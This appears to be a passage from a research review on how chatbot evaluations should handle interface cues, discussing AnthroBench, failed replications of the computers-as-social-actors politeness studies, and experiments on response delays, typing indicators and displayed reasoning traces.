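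This division already exists to some extent. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) contrasts "upstream" work, which tries to shape general models and judges risk largely by their capabilities, with "downstream" work on the safety of particular applications, and considers what each could learn from the other. NIST has been drafting guidance for both kinds of test. Besides its guide to automated benchmarks, it published a draft framework in August 2026 that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), is meant to help organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

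The best reason to test the model and the interface separately is that separate tests help identify what caused a failure. For example, 200 people with colds might ask a voice app about a painkiller, and 30 of them might then take two products containing acetaminophen. The model may have given bad advice, or the software may have misheard the name of the medicine. The advice may also have been sound, but delivered in a voice so soothing that nobody took the warning seriously. The count of 30 doesn't show which of these happened, and each problem needs a different fix.

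A product can also pass a joint test because a flaw in the interface hides a flaw in the model. If the model gives dangerous advice but the app is so slow that most people give up before they see it, few will be harmed. The company may then speed up the app and discover the problem only when its first real customers use it, though a separate test of the model would have found it.

The International Network's guide offers some support for separate testing. It tells evaluators to identify the components of whatever they are measuring and test them separately, or at least make sure that one doesn't distort the result for another. The guide is referring to the skills that make up a model's ability, such as reading a question and doing the arithmetic, but the same reasoning applies to a model and a voice.

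These arguments don't rule out testing the model and the voice together. A researcher who varies each independently within one experiment can both detect a failure and trace it, though this requires recruiting more people. An engineer can also start with a joint test and go back to separate tests if it fails, since a failure has to be detected before anyone can trace it.

Some failures appear only when the model and interface are used together. Suppose the model team confirms that every answer about acetaminophen contains a warning, which comes in the last sentence, and the voice team confirms that users can interrupt the app. Both teams have done their jobs properly, but neither has tested for the many users who interrupt after hearing "yes, that's usually fine" and never reach the warning.

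*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes the general point that some harms, and some forms of accountability, apply "only to the *combination* of model and application context". Weidinger and colleagues agree that risks can arise from the interaction of technical and human factors, so under their division of labour someone still has to test those interactions. When one company makes both the model and the app, its managers can assign the task. When a small firm builds on another company's model, each may assume that the other has done it, and the law may not settle who is responsible. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy partly addresses this by advising developers to retest safeguards whenever a model becomes part of a larger system.

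### What companies already measure

Product companies might reply that they already examine the model and interface together every day. They collect telemetry, which is automatic records of what people do in an app, and run A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users. With millions of users, they can detect effects far too small to find in a university study. On this view, a company would notice problems caused by a new voice before they showed up in any benchmark.

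Whether a company would notice a problem with its app depends on what it records, and the usual measures can favor the worse version. An app that tells people with colds to read the labels on both medicine boxes may lead some of them to put down their phones. In an A/B test scored by time spent in the app, that version could lose to one that simply reassured them. The app also has no record of what medicine people take.

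Vishwarupe and colleagues accept what they consider the better form of the objection, "standardize what practitioners already do". Companies could keep their random assignment and large numbers of users, but also record whether people checked an answer, followed a wrong one or later regretted a decision. This is possible at scale, since researchers have already combined an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users' emotional well-being, as Ibrahim and colleagues note in their paper on interactive evaluations.

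Getting access to the data is a harder problem than choosing a method. Companies own the logs, which are full of private information, and outsiders seldom get to see them. Logs alone also can't establish cause. People who talk to a chatbot for hours may become lonelier because of it, or they may talk to it because they are lonely. An A/B test could help separate these explanations, but the company decides whether to run it and whether to publish the result.

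### A cheap test backed by a human study

Ibrahim and colleagues would accept cheap model-only tests for behaviours that experiments have already shown to affect people. The most developed example of this compromise is AnthroBench, which was built to measure how far a model presents itself as human (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*).

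AnthroBench covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of feelings or other inner states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user, for instance through empathy. The researchers wrote 120 opening messages, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, from friendship to planning a trip, which gave 960 conversations for each model. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the user for five turns.

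Three other models then judged each of the 4,800 replies for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. The last behaviour, using words like "I" and "me", needed only a word count. The four models tested, all from 2024, had similar profiles, with a lot of relationship-building. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-question test would have missed them.

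So far the benchmark has only counted behaviours in text. The researchers checked the counts against human labels and found that the judging models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The International Network recommends this kind of check for any automated scoring. The check shows that the models count what a person would count, but not that the behaviours affect users.

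To test for an effect, the researchers randomly assigned 1,101 adults to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. A system prompt made one version show many of the human-like behaviours and the other few. Each participant chatted in a text box for 10 to 20 minutes and then rated how human-like the system was. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5 for the first version and 3.25 for the second.

The participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and software estimated whether their wording suited a human or a thing. In the typical description, wording that suited a human was about four times as likely as wording that suited a thing for the more human-like version, and about three times as likely for the other. This second measure is useful because participants didn't know their wording was being assessed this way, although the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

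Random assignment makes this good evidence that the behaviours, taken together, change how people see a chatbot. The prompts changed all 14 behaviours at once, so the study doesn't show which ones matter. The two versions also differed much more than the four commercial models do, so we don't know from this study whether users would notice the smaller differences between those models. Seeing a chatbot as human-like is also different from over-relying on it, so researchers would need another experiment linking these perceptions to what people do before they could use AnthroBench as a test for harm.

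The compromise has a stricter limit for interfaces. AnthroBench calculates its score from the words of the conversation, so adding typing dots or a warm voice to the same words leaves the score unchanged, whatever the effect on the user. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this in their definitions, which cover only "content cues" and exclude voice. Their human study has the same limit, since everyone in it used a text box. Neither the benchmark nor the study behind it could show whether a voice would raise the rating of the less human-like version from 3.25 to 3.8.

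Transcribing a spoken product and scoring the transcript doesn't solve this because, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, a transcript loses prosody, the rhythm and tone that can make a sentence sarcastic or sincere. It would be better to repeat the human study with the voice switched on. If the same behaviours had the same effects, testers could keep using the text score for voice products. If not, they would need a new proxy, and perhaps another when the voice changed.

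### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views can agree that model-only tests are useful, especially for dangerous capabilities. Their disagreement about the interface depends largely on facts that experiments can establish.

The first question is whether surface cues, such as a delay or a voice, change what users believe and do, and by how much. If the effect is tiny, evaluators lose little by ignoring it. If it is large but similar for every model, specialists can measure it separately. The case for testing the model and interface together is strongest if a cue's effect depends on the model, for example if a warm voice does no harm with an accurate model but makes a sycophantic one much more persuasive.

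People also disagree about whether model scores predict outcomes for users. If the models with the best sycophancy scores also led to the fewest bad decisions across several apps, a cheap test of the model alone would be a reasonable substitute for an expensive test that includes the interface, even though it leaves out almost everything the user sees. But a good score would be of little use to someone choosing a product if the ranking changed from app to app.

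Finally, product tests may be hard to finish in time. A three-month study of an app that changes every week may describe a version that no longer exists, and a company may refuse outsiders the access they need. But a product test can be useful without covering every version. One careful experiment on a common feature, such as a voice, could inform decisions about many apps if its results hold beyond the app studied.

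## Whether people treat computers as social actors

There would be less reason to test typing dots or a synthetic voice on real users if people treated a chatbot as they treat a calculator. The main argument that they don't is the computers as social actors thesis, or CASA, which holds that people apply social rules to machines. If that is right, a well-timed pause or a friendly voice might make the person with the cold readier to take the second medicine, even if that person understands how chatbots work. The thesis comes from experiments that Clifford Nass and his colleagues ran with desktop computers in the 1990s. Attempts to repeat the best-known one have mostly failed.

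### Rating a computer to its face

People soften criticism when they give it to the person concerned. A student who tells friends that a course was dull may tell the lecturer that it was interesting. In 1994, Nass, Steuer and Tauber reported that people are polite to computers in the same way. Heyselaar (2023) repeated their procedure almost 30 years later and describes it in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

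A desktop computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. It then set a 12-question test, told every student that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching, so that the polite response was clearly to agree. Finally, the students rated the sessions on 21 scales for qualities such as "helpful" and "friendly", some using the same machine and others an identical one in the next room. The software called itself "this computer", never "I", and had no face or voice.

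Students who answered on the same machine gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 for those who moved next door. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies because they expected honest opinions to differ more than polite ones. Each of these groups had only ten students, and another ten filled in a paper questionnaire. In 1999, Nass, Moon and Carney reported the same pattern with a text-based computer and with one that spoke, using 30 participants for each.

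*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes several related experiments from the same decade. People rated a computer more favourably when they were told it was their teammate. They thought a machine with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about computers. They also preferred computers that flattered them, which suggested early on that sycophancy might please users.

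Another experiment varied both the voice that delivered an evaluation and the computer it came from. Lombard and Xu (2021) report in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* that changing the voice had more effect than changing the computer on how accurate and fair people thought the evaluation was. If that still holds, users may perceive a second speaker when a company gives its assistant a second voice.

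### Habit, belief or the programmer

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attribute these results to habit. People learn scripts, which are standard ways of behaving in familiar situations, such as ordering a drink or answering someone who asks "how did I do?", and can follow them without much thought. When a computer uses words, takes turns and acts as a tutor, those few cues trigger the script, and the user overlooks the signs that there is nobody to offend. Nass and Moon call this response mindless, meaning automatic.

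Reeves and Nass had already explained this by arguing that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so they have no automatic way of treating a talking machine differently. According to Heyselaar, they concluded that everyone responds this way, whatever their age or experience. That makes the theory easier to test, because it predicts that a few decades of living with computers would not have changed how people respond.

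A simpler explanation is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things that aren't human. Nass used the word himself at first, writing in the talk summary *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992) that "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism". By 2000, Nass and Moon had rejected it as an explanation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that participants were experienced users and showed these effects even while denying that computers deserved social treatment.

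People's denials that they treat computers as social actors are weaker evidence than they seem, because few would admit to sparing a computer's feelings, and people can attribute human qualities to a machine without noticing. Lombard and Xu therefore allow for both mindless and deliberate anthropomorphism.

Users might also have the programmer in mind. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. They gave all participants the same session at a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, both groups should respond the same way. The politeness experiment is also relevant, because both machines presumably ran software by the same programmer. A student who wanted to spare the programmer's feelings therefore had little reason to be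 kinder on one machine than on the other.

These explanations matter for design. A label saying "this is an AI" might correct users who sincerely believe that a chatbot has feelings, but it may do little if users are following social scripts, since Nass's students already knew they were using a computer. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* takes a position in between, that disclosure leaves the cues in place but may change how users interpret them.

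About 70% of people in a survey covered by TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* said that they were polite to AI. This is weak evidence about whether people automatically respond to computers as social actors, because the respondents know they are being polite and some may just be keeping up good manners.

### The effect shrinks or disappears

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people in the Netherlands. The procedure followed the original, including the self-praise, but left out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or the other one. The spread of the ratings did not differ reliably either.

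The gap in 1994 was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. The new result, from groups of 74 and 58 people, is consistent with a true effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. People may still be slightly polite to desktop computers, but an effect of the original size is very unlikely under these conditions.

Heyselaar mentions two other possible reasons for the null result. The hardware was different, and people used to cloud storage may have assumed that the first computer could see what they typed on the second, so they might have been polite on both. The second explanation is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it. Their average was about as high as the polite group's in 1994, which could mean that people were polite on both machines or that they actually liked the tutoring session.

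Robots should provide a stronger test, since they have bodies and can gesture. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2020 paper by Leichtmann and Nitsch as a failed replication. They had 107 students at a German military university chat for about 90 seconds with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper made small talk about topics such as favourite colours and pets. Then either Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked each student to rate Pepper and the conversation.

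Pepper's average score for likability was 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Pepper scored highest when the tablet, the least human-like of the three, asked. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that they would have needed 222 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The students also rated the conversation itself highly, so they may have had little criticism to hide.

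Other results are mixed. Gambino and colleagues count a smartphone study by Carolus and colleagues among the evidence for CASA. But the comparison closest to the original study, between rating a phone on that phone and rating it on another one, showed practically no difference. Ratings were lower only when people answered on their own phones, perhaps because they felt freer to be honest or because their own phones reminded them of something they liked better. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger added pictures or voices to surveys in three studies, each with more than 1,000 participants, to see whether people would present themselves more favorably. They found one significant effect, which was very small.

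Heyselaar argues that people responded socially to computers because the technology was new. In the early 1990s few homes had internet access, and even daily users mostly wrote documents and email, so a computer that taught them and asked for their opinion surprised them. On this account, later studies found social responses to technology that was still new, such as car navigation voices in 2005, but not to technology that had become familiar.

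The effect may also have been small all along. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, most experiments of that size would miss it, and any that found it would overstate it at least threefold. Journals also tend to publish statistically significant results. However, Nass and his colleagues found the pattern with both text and speech, which counts in favour of the original finding.

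Novelty is hard to test by sorting old studies, because someone has to decide afterwards what counted as new. Heyselaar classes a text chatbot from 2003 and robots from 2021 as familiar, though most people had probably spent little time talking to either. The 107 students who met Pepper showed no reliable politeness effect, even though only five of them had ever taken part in a robot experiment. The failed replications are therefore good reason to doubt the large effect of 1994, but only weak evidence that familiarity removed it.

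### New scripts and unequal cues

Gambino and colleagues keep the idea of scripts but drop the assumption that they must come from human conversation. After years with phones, voice assistants and chatbots, people may have learned separate scripts for machines. Someone might give a chatbot a curt order as automatically as they would thank a shop assistant, because they have learned that chatbots don't take offence. They would fail the politeness test even though they were responding out of habit.

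On this theory, responses can grow or fade with experience. Gambino and colleagues cite research in which people had no particular trust in a smartphone assistant at first but developed it over two months. They also cite a study in which children's social responses to robots declined over time, apparently because the robots didn't meet the children's expectations.

The revision explains the conflicting results a little too easily. Under it, people who are polite to a machine are following a human script, and people who aren't have learned a machine script. To test the theory, a researcher would have to say in advance which script a group has learned and what it makes them do. Gambino and colleagues recommend exploratory research to identify the scripts, along with studies that follow people over time.

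In their revision, Lombard and Xu divide the cues into primary cues, each of which should be enough to prompt a social response, and secondary cues, which may or may not. The primary cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape. Secondary cues include language, movement, size and a machine-sounding voice. By this account, an avatar or a realistic voice is a better candidate for testing than slightly friendlier wording.

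Lombard and Xu treat the timing of a reply as one of the cues that make a chatbot seem responsive, and they consider responsiveness enough to prompt a social response. They don't claim that a delay alone could prompt one, so their theory makes no clear prediction about an added pause or a typing indicator.

Pepper is an awkward case for them, because it has a human-like shape and gestured throughout the conversation. Students reported more social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, when Pepper asked for the ratings than when the tablet did, but they didn't give Pepper better ratings. A primary cue may produce one social response without producing others, so evaluators can't infer over-reliance from a questionnaire about social presence.

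### People talking to language models

Many chatbot researchers still expect CASA to hold. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that it should apply to language models because they are still an emerging technology and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that Nass's experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can adapt to a user and remember earlier conversations.

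In the most useful recent experiment, *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete a series of written tasks with a conversational AI, shown with a human face, a robot icon or no icon. Participants' politeness fell as they went on, rose briefly when a second task began, and then fell again. They stayed polite for longer when the icon was a human face.

People also become less polite over the course of conversations with each other. Lazebnik and colleagues found that politeness declined faster with the AI than in a set of conversations between humans, but those came from a separate dataset, so differences in the people or the tasks may explain part of the gap. The comparison between icons is fairer because the researchers assigned the icons at random.

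These results only partly fit the idea that the response fades with familiarity. Politeness declined within a session, as that idea predicts, but its recovery at the second task suggests that a fresh start can restore some of it. Frequent AI users also appeared less polite, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness.

The face is a surface cue, but it can affect the model's later inputs, because politer users send different messages. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites research in which rude prompts made language models perform worse. If both findings hold in the same product, showing a face beside the text box could slightly improve the model's answers by making users more polite. A model-only test would miss this effect because its scripted user never sees the face.

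Mitiaeva and Xiao studied 15,881 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and 10,784 between pairs of people. They measured how closely each message matched the previous one in vocabulary, style, emotional tone and markers of politeness. In conversations between people, replies tended to match more closely after softening phrases such as "perhaps" and "sorry", but they tended to match less closely when ChatGPT had used those phrases.

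This suggests that the same polite words work differently when they come from a machine, contrary to the simplest version of CASA. But the comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users mostly wanted something done, while the human pairs were making conversation about set topics, and ChatGPT's messages were far longer. Mitiaeva and Xiao checked that message length and changes of topic did not reverse the result, but they did not assign the softening phrases at random, so the phrases may not have caused the difference.

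*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of a 2019 study, tested a chatbot writing style that marketing researchers call a conversational human voice. As in the original study, the style increased social presence, which in turn improved people's opinion of the brand. The effects were generally smaller this time, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. Familiarity with chatbots might explain the weaker effects, but replications often find smaller effects than the originals for purely statistical reasons.

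AnthroBench's human study likewise found that a chatbot's wording changes how human it seems. Both studies changed what the chatbot wrote, so they are more direct evidence for testing the model's output than for testing the interface.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner, such as a chatbot or robot, and the two performed equally well. People helped artificial partners less, felt less moral concern towards them, and found them less likeable, less competent and less socially present. *One size fits all?*, a 2026 study of robots, similarly found that people did not show robots the consideration they show other people.

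Trust followed a different pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that people trusted artificial and human partners about equally overall, and adapted to both about equally, including by taking their advice. Their search ended in February 2024, so the review largely predates today's chatbots, and the results for self-reported trust varied widely between studies. Still, the person with the cold could regard a chatbot as a mere tool, feel no urge to be polite to it, and follow its advice as readily as a pharmacist's.

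### Testing a cue more than once

In their review, Zhou and colleagues compared machines with humans, while Nass's experiments mostly compared one computer with another. Nass's comparison is closer to what an evaluator needs, because a company choosing a voice needs to know whether the voice makes people accept more wrong answers than plain text does, not whether people would believe a human even more readily.

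An interface cue can also affect users without prompting any social response. Visitors to the French government site may have preferred streamed answers because they found them easier to follow, or because instant ones looked careless. The failures to replicate CASA therefore don't show that interfaces are harmless, and they are especially weak evidence about voices and avatars, since Heyselaar's computer had neither. The experiments of the 1990s also don't prove that typing dots will increase trust in a chatbot today, so that effect still needs to be tested.

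A single test is hard to interpret because an interface's effect on users can change over time. Suppose a new voice raises the share of wrong answers that people follow from 30% to 45% on the first day. A month later the figure might be 32%, because the novelty has worn off, or 60%, because users have come to rely on the voice. Testers can't tell from the first-day result which will happen, and the product is far more dangerous in the second case.

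To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for several weeks, alongside a group using the same model without the voice. They need the second group because people's reliance may change anyway as they learn where the model makes mistakes. They should also recruit both novices and regular users, who may respond differently, as they do in research on delays. In the experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, politeness recovered when a new task began, so it would be sensible to repeat the test after a major redesign, which might make a familiar product feel new again.

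The original politeness experiment also suggests a possible bias in user surveys: some users may rate a chatbot more kindly when the chatbot itself asks for the rating. The replications suggest that any such bias is small on a desktop computer, but none of these studies repeated the comparison with a language-model chatbot. A researcher could easily do so by having half the participants rate the chatbot inside the conversation and the other half on a separate form.

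## Response delays and typing indicators

A delay is the easiest surface cue to study, because researchers can change when an answer appears and leave everything else the same.

For *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Felicia Tan and three colleagues built a chat page that delayed GPT-4o's answers. Their server passed each message to GPT-4o immediately but held the answer until a set time had passed, then released it at 25 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). The wait before the first token appears is called the *time to first token*. Once it began to appear, a 250-token answer took ten seconds to finish, however long the wait had been. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor. The researchers left out labels such as "thinking" to isolate the effect of waiting.

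### Two, nine and twenty seconds

Tan and colleagues analysed data from 240 US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. They randomly assigned each person a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply and three tasks, either all creation or all advice. In the creation tasks, people wrote a slogan, thought up activities for distracted pupils and filled in the missing middle of an article. In the advice tasks, they made recommendations to a coworker who couldn't concentrate at home, reviewed a memo comparing a promotion with a new job, and improved a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities.

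The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, while usefulness ratings at 20 seconds did not differ reliably from those at either shorter wait. Both increases from 2 to 9 seconds are about 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small. After a standard correction for testing seven ratings at once, the thoughtfulness result would be only just significant and the usefulness result would no longer be significant.

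The length of the wait did not significantly affect agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant", the number of prompts people sent, how often they copied text, or how demanding they found the work. The type of task had more effect on behaviour. People sent an average of 6.2 new prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

These results don't contradict the French government website study, where a longer first wait made users slightly less likely to ask a second question. At the rate found there, increasing the wait from 2 to 20 seconds would lower the chance of a second question by only about four percentage points, which an experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss. Tan's participants were also paid to finish their tasks, while visitors to the website could leave whenever they liked.

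Some press accounts overstated the study's findings. WSN, a student newspaper at New York University, wrote that people rated slower replies as more useful and intelligent "despite identical output across conditions". An online article headlined *Study: AI Chatbots Deliberately Slow Responses to Boost User Trust* added that slower replies seemed more trustworthy. But the questionnaire had no question about intelligence, and trust did not change significantly. The answers weren't identical either, because each participant held a live conversation with GPT-4o. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* mentions undue trust in slow systems only as a possible consequence.

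Random assignment should make the answers about equally good on average in all three groups, but waiting can change what people type. Twelve participants reported adapting to the delay, seven of them in the 20-second group. One described putting as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid another wait. Fuller prompts may produce better answers, so part of the higher ratings could reflect real improvements in the text. This would not show up in the number of prompts. The evidence from the French website is cleaner on this point because voters there preferred the streamed version of identical text.

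Tan and colleagues also excluded 69 of the 309 people with usable logs, 63 because their median wait was more than 120% of its target and six for other reasons. The 120% rule is sensible, since someone who typically waited four seconds never experienced the 2-second condition. But a server can only lengthen a wait. A reply that takes three seconds to start exceeds the 2.4-second limit for the shortest wait but is far below the 10.8-second limit for the middle one, so the rule probably removed people mostly from the 2-second group. If those people had worse connections or wrote longer prompts than the others, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable. Reanalyzing the data with all 63 in their original groups would show whether excluding them affects the results.

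### When waiting backfires

In an earlier experiment, a much shorter delay had opposite effects depending on whether people had used a chatbot before. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, had 202 people from a university's student pool ask a chatbot for a better mobile phone plan. The chatbot replied either instantly or after 2.3 seconds on average. The delay raised the average rating of social presence from 3.12 to 3.80 out of 7 among first-time users and lowered it from 4.25 to 3.74 among the rest. Across all participants, the average was almost the same without the delay (3.71) as with it (3.76).

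The researchers attribute this to what each group expected. Novices had only chatted with humans, who need time to type, so an instant reply seemed unnatural. Experienced users knew that chatbots answered at once and may have wondered why this one didn't. The explanation is plausible, but prior chatbot use can't be randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The 2.3-second delay was also about as long as the shortest wait in Tan's experiment. Everyone in that experiment would have counted as experienced, yet they gave higher ratings after longer waits. Perhaps users have since got used to reasoning models, which can take many seconds to answer. If so, results about which delays users find suspicious go out of date as products change.

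People are less patient in spoken conversation, where the usual gap between speakers is under a second. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wore virtual reality headsets and talked to nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. The characters began answering 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the person stopped speaking. During the wait, a character did nothing, had a spinning icon above it with a processing sound, or touched its chin or head and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

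When the characters did nothing during the wait, people rated the slowest ones as less competent and less engaging than the fastest, felt more awkward with them and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 people, 33 picked a character that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. The human-like fillers made the 4-second and 6.5-second waits seem shorter, but they did not significantly improve any other rating at any given delay. The icon and sound had no significant effect on anything.

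A 9-second wait made text answers seem more useful, while a 6.5-second wait made talking characters seem less competent. The experiments differed in many ways besides speech, and nobody has yet tested the same waits in text and speech with the same questions. Still, a company that adds a pause to its text app because of Tan's results shouldn't assume the pause will also help in voice mode.

An app can also explain its response speed. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested online with 194 people whether such explanations affect trust. One chatbot replied almost instantly, as if looking up stored answers, and another took longer to give longer answers, as if composing them. Half the participants with each chatbot also read a short justification for its speed. The justification increased trust in the instant chatbot but had no effect on trust in the delayed one.

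The researchers set both speeds themselves, and they accept that such justifications need not describe how a system works. The increase in trust therefore came from a sentence about the chatbot, not from better answers. *The Effect of Chatbots Response Latency on Users' Trust* found that delays matched to the length of the reply increased cognitive trust (confidence in a system's ability) but not affective trust (an emotional bond with it). This finding and Tan's null result leave the evidence mixed on whether delay alone raises trust.

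### Typing dots and staged typing

Typing dots signal that a reply is coming. Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, tested whether the dots make waiting more tolerable. They showed 214 people a recorded chat in which a customer books a hotel room. The chatbot answered instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20, and during the wait the screen showed either animated dots or nothing. Long waits reduced satisfaction, but less so when the dots appeared, apparently because they increased social presence.

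Participants watched a video of someone else's conversation. The video lasted three minutes with 20-second waits and 52 seconds with instant replies, so they may have been rating a tedious video as much as a slow chatbot. They also rated their satisfaction with the service, not whether the chatbot was right. The results suggest that a typing indicator might keep the person with the cold from giving up before a warning arrives. They don't show whether it would make that person more likely to believe bad advice.

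Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, made a chatbot type like a person. Their software takes a finished reply from the model and displays it with pauses, then deletes, inserts or replaces words as if the writer had reconsidered. It chooses the words at random and takes replacements from a list of synonyms. A user who sees the chatbot replace a word might take this as a sign of care or doubt, but the edit is unrelated to the answer's reliability.

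Participants chatted about hobbies with three versions of a chatbot and did not know whether their partners were human. On a five-point scale for human-likeness, plain typing scored 2.5, typing with pauses 1.7, and typing with pauses and corrections 2.9. Six people preferred the version that corrected itself, three the plain one, and two the one that only paused. With 11 usable participants, none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. The chatbots also repeated themselves and lost track of the conversation, which several people complained about. The experiment is more useful for showing that companies can build such an interface than for showing how it affects users.

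### Displayed thinking

Many apps now show text about what the model is supposedly thinking while users wait, and this display is itself a surface cue. A model that reasons before answering produces intermediate text called a reasoning trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the trace from the form in which users see it, such as a summary or a diagram, and doesn't treat the trace as a faithful record of the model's computation.

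In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested a "thinking" panel that was unrelated to how the model reached its answer. They asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Some received a short suggestion straight away. Others first spent five seconds viewing the panel, which presented the chatbot either as caring or as an expert. GPT-4o wrote the panel and the suggestion from separate prompts, and the suggestion prompt was the same for everyone.

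One panel contained a promise of guidance based on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The suggestion that followed was to set aside time each week to call or visit one's parents.

The expert panel raised scores on a scale of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Only one of the four statements on that scale concerns trust, so the increase may come mostly from people feeling understood. The caring panel made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathetic, but neither panel significantly changed how competent it seemed. Some participants were disappointed because the panel had led them to expect better advice than they got.

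Only people who saw a panel had to wait five seconds, so comparing them with people who saw no panel mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the delay. The words must have had some effect of their own, because the caring panel made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than the expert panel did after the same wait. To separate the two effects fully, the researchers would need a group that waited five seconds with no text.

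Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, varied the timing and content of an explanation independently. Their 68 participants checked simple facts, such as whether Miami is on the West Coast, and saw the reasoning alongside the answer, after a delay or when they clicked a button. The timing made no significant difference, but participants accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty and 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt.

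In the Miami example, the answer is correct even when the reasoning contains a mistake. Accepting it is the right decision, so the high acceptance rates don't necessarily show over-reliance. With only about 23 people per timing, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of delay.

Measuring over-reliance requires showing people some wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, chosen to be too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers, and the other four groups also saw some kind of explanation. How often people accepted wrong answers can be calculated from the reported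 accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and was 41.9% among those who saw the full reasoning trace. The trace made people much more likely to accept right answers and hardly changed how often they accepted wrong ones. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning traces increase false trust and persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, because it increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

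Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The most promising explanations gave arguments on both sides. They were the only type that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than about a point. Summaries, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, made little difference.

### A false sign of effort, or time to think

Two explanations could account for the higher ratings that a delay produces, and they have opposite implications for safety.

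People tend to judge how good something is by how much work seems to have gone into it, a habit called the effort heuristic. In Tan's experiment, 43 of the 140 people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. One of Cox's participants gained confidence because the chatbot "was really processing before responding", although the researchers had fixed the display at five seconds for everyone. Tan and colleagues also cite a study in which users of image generators sometimes rated the same picture more highly after a longer wait.

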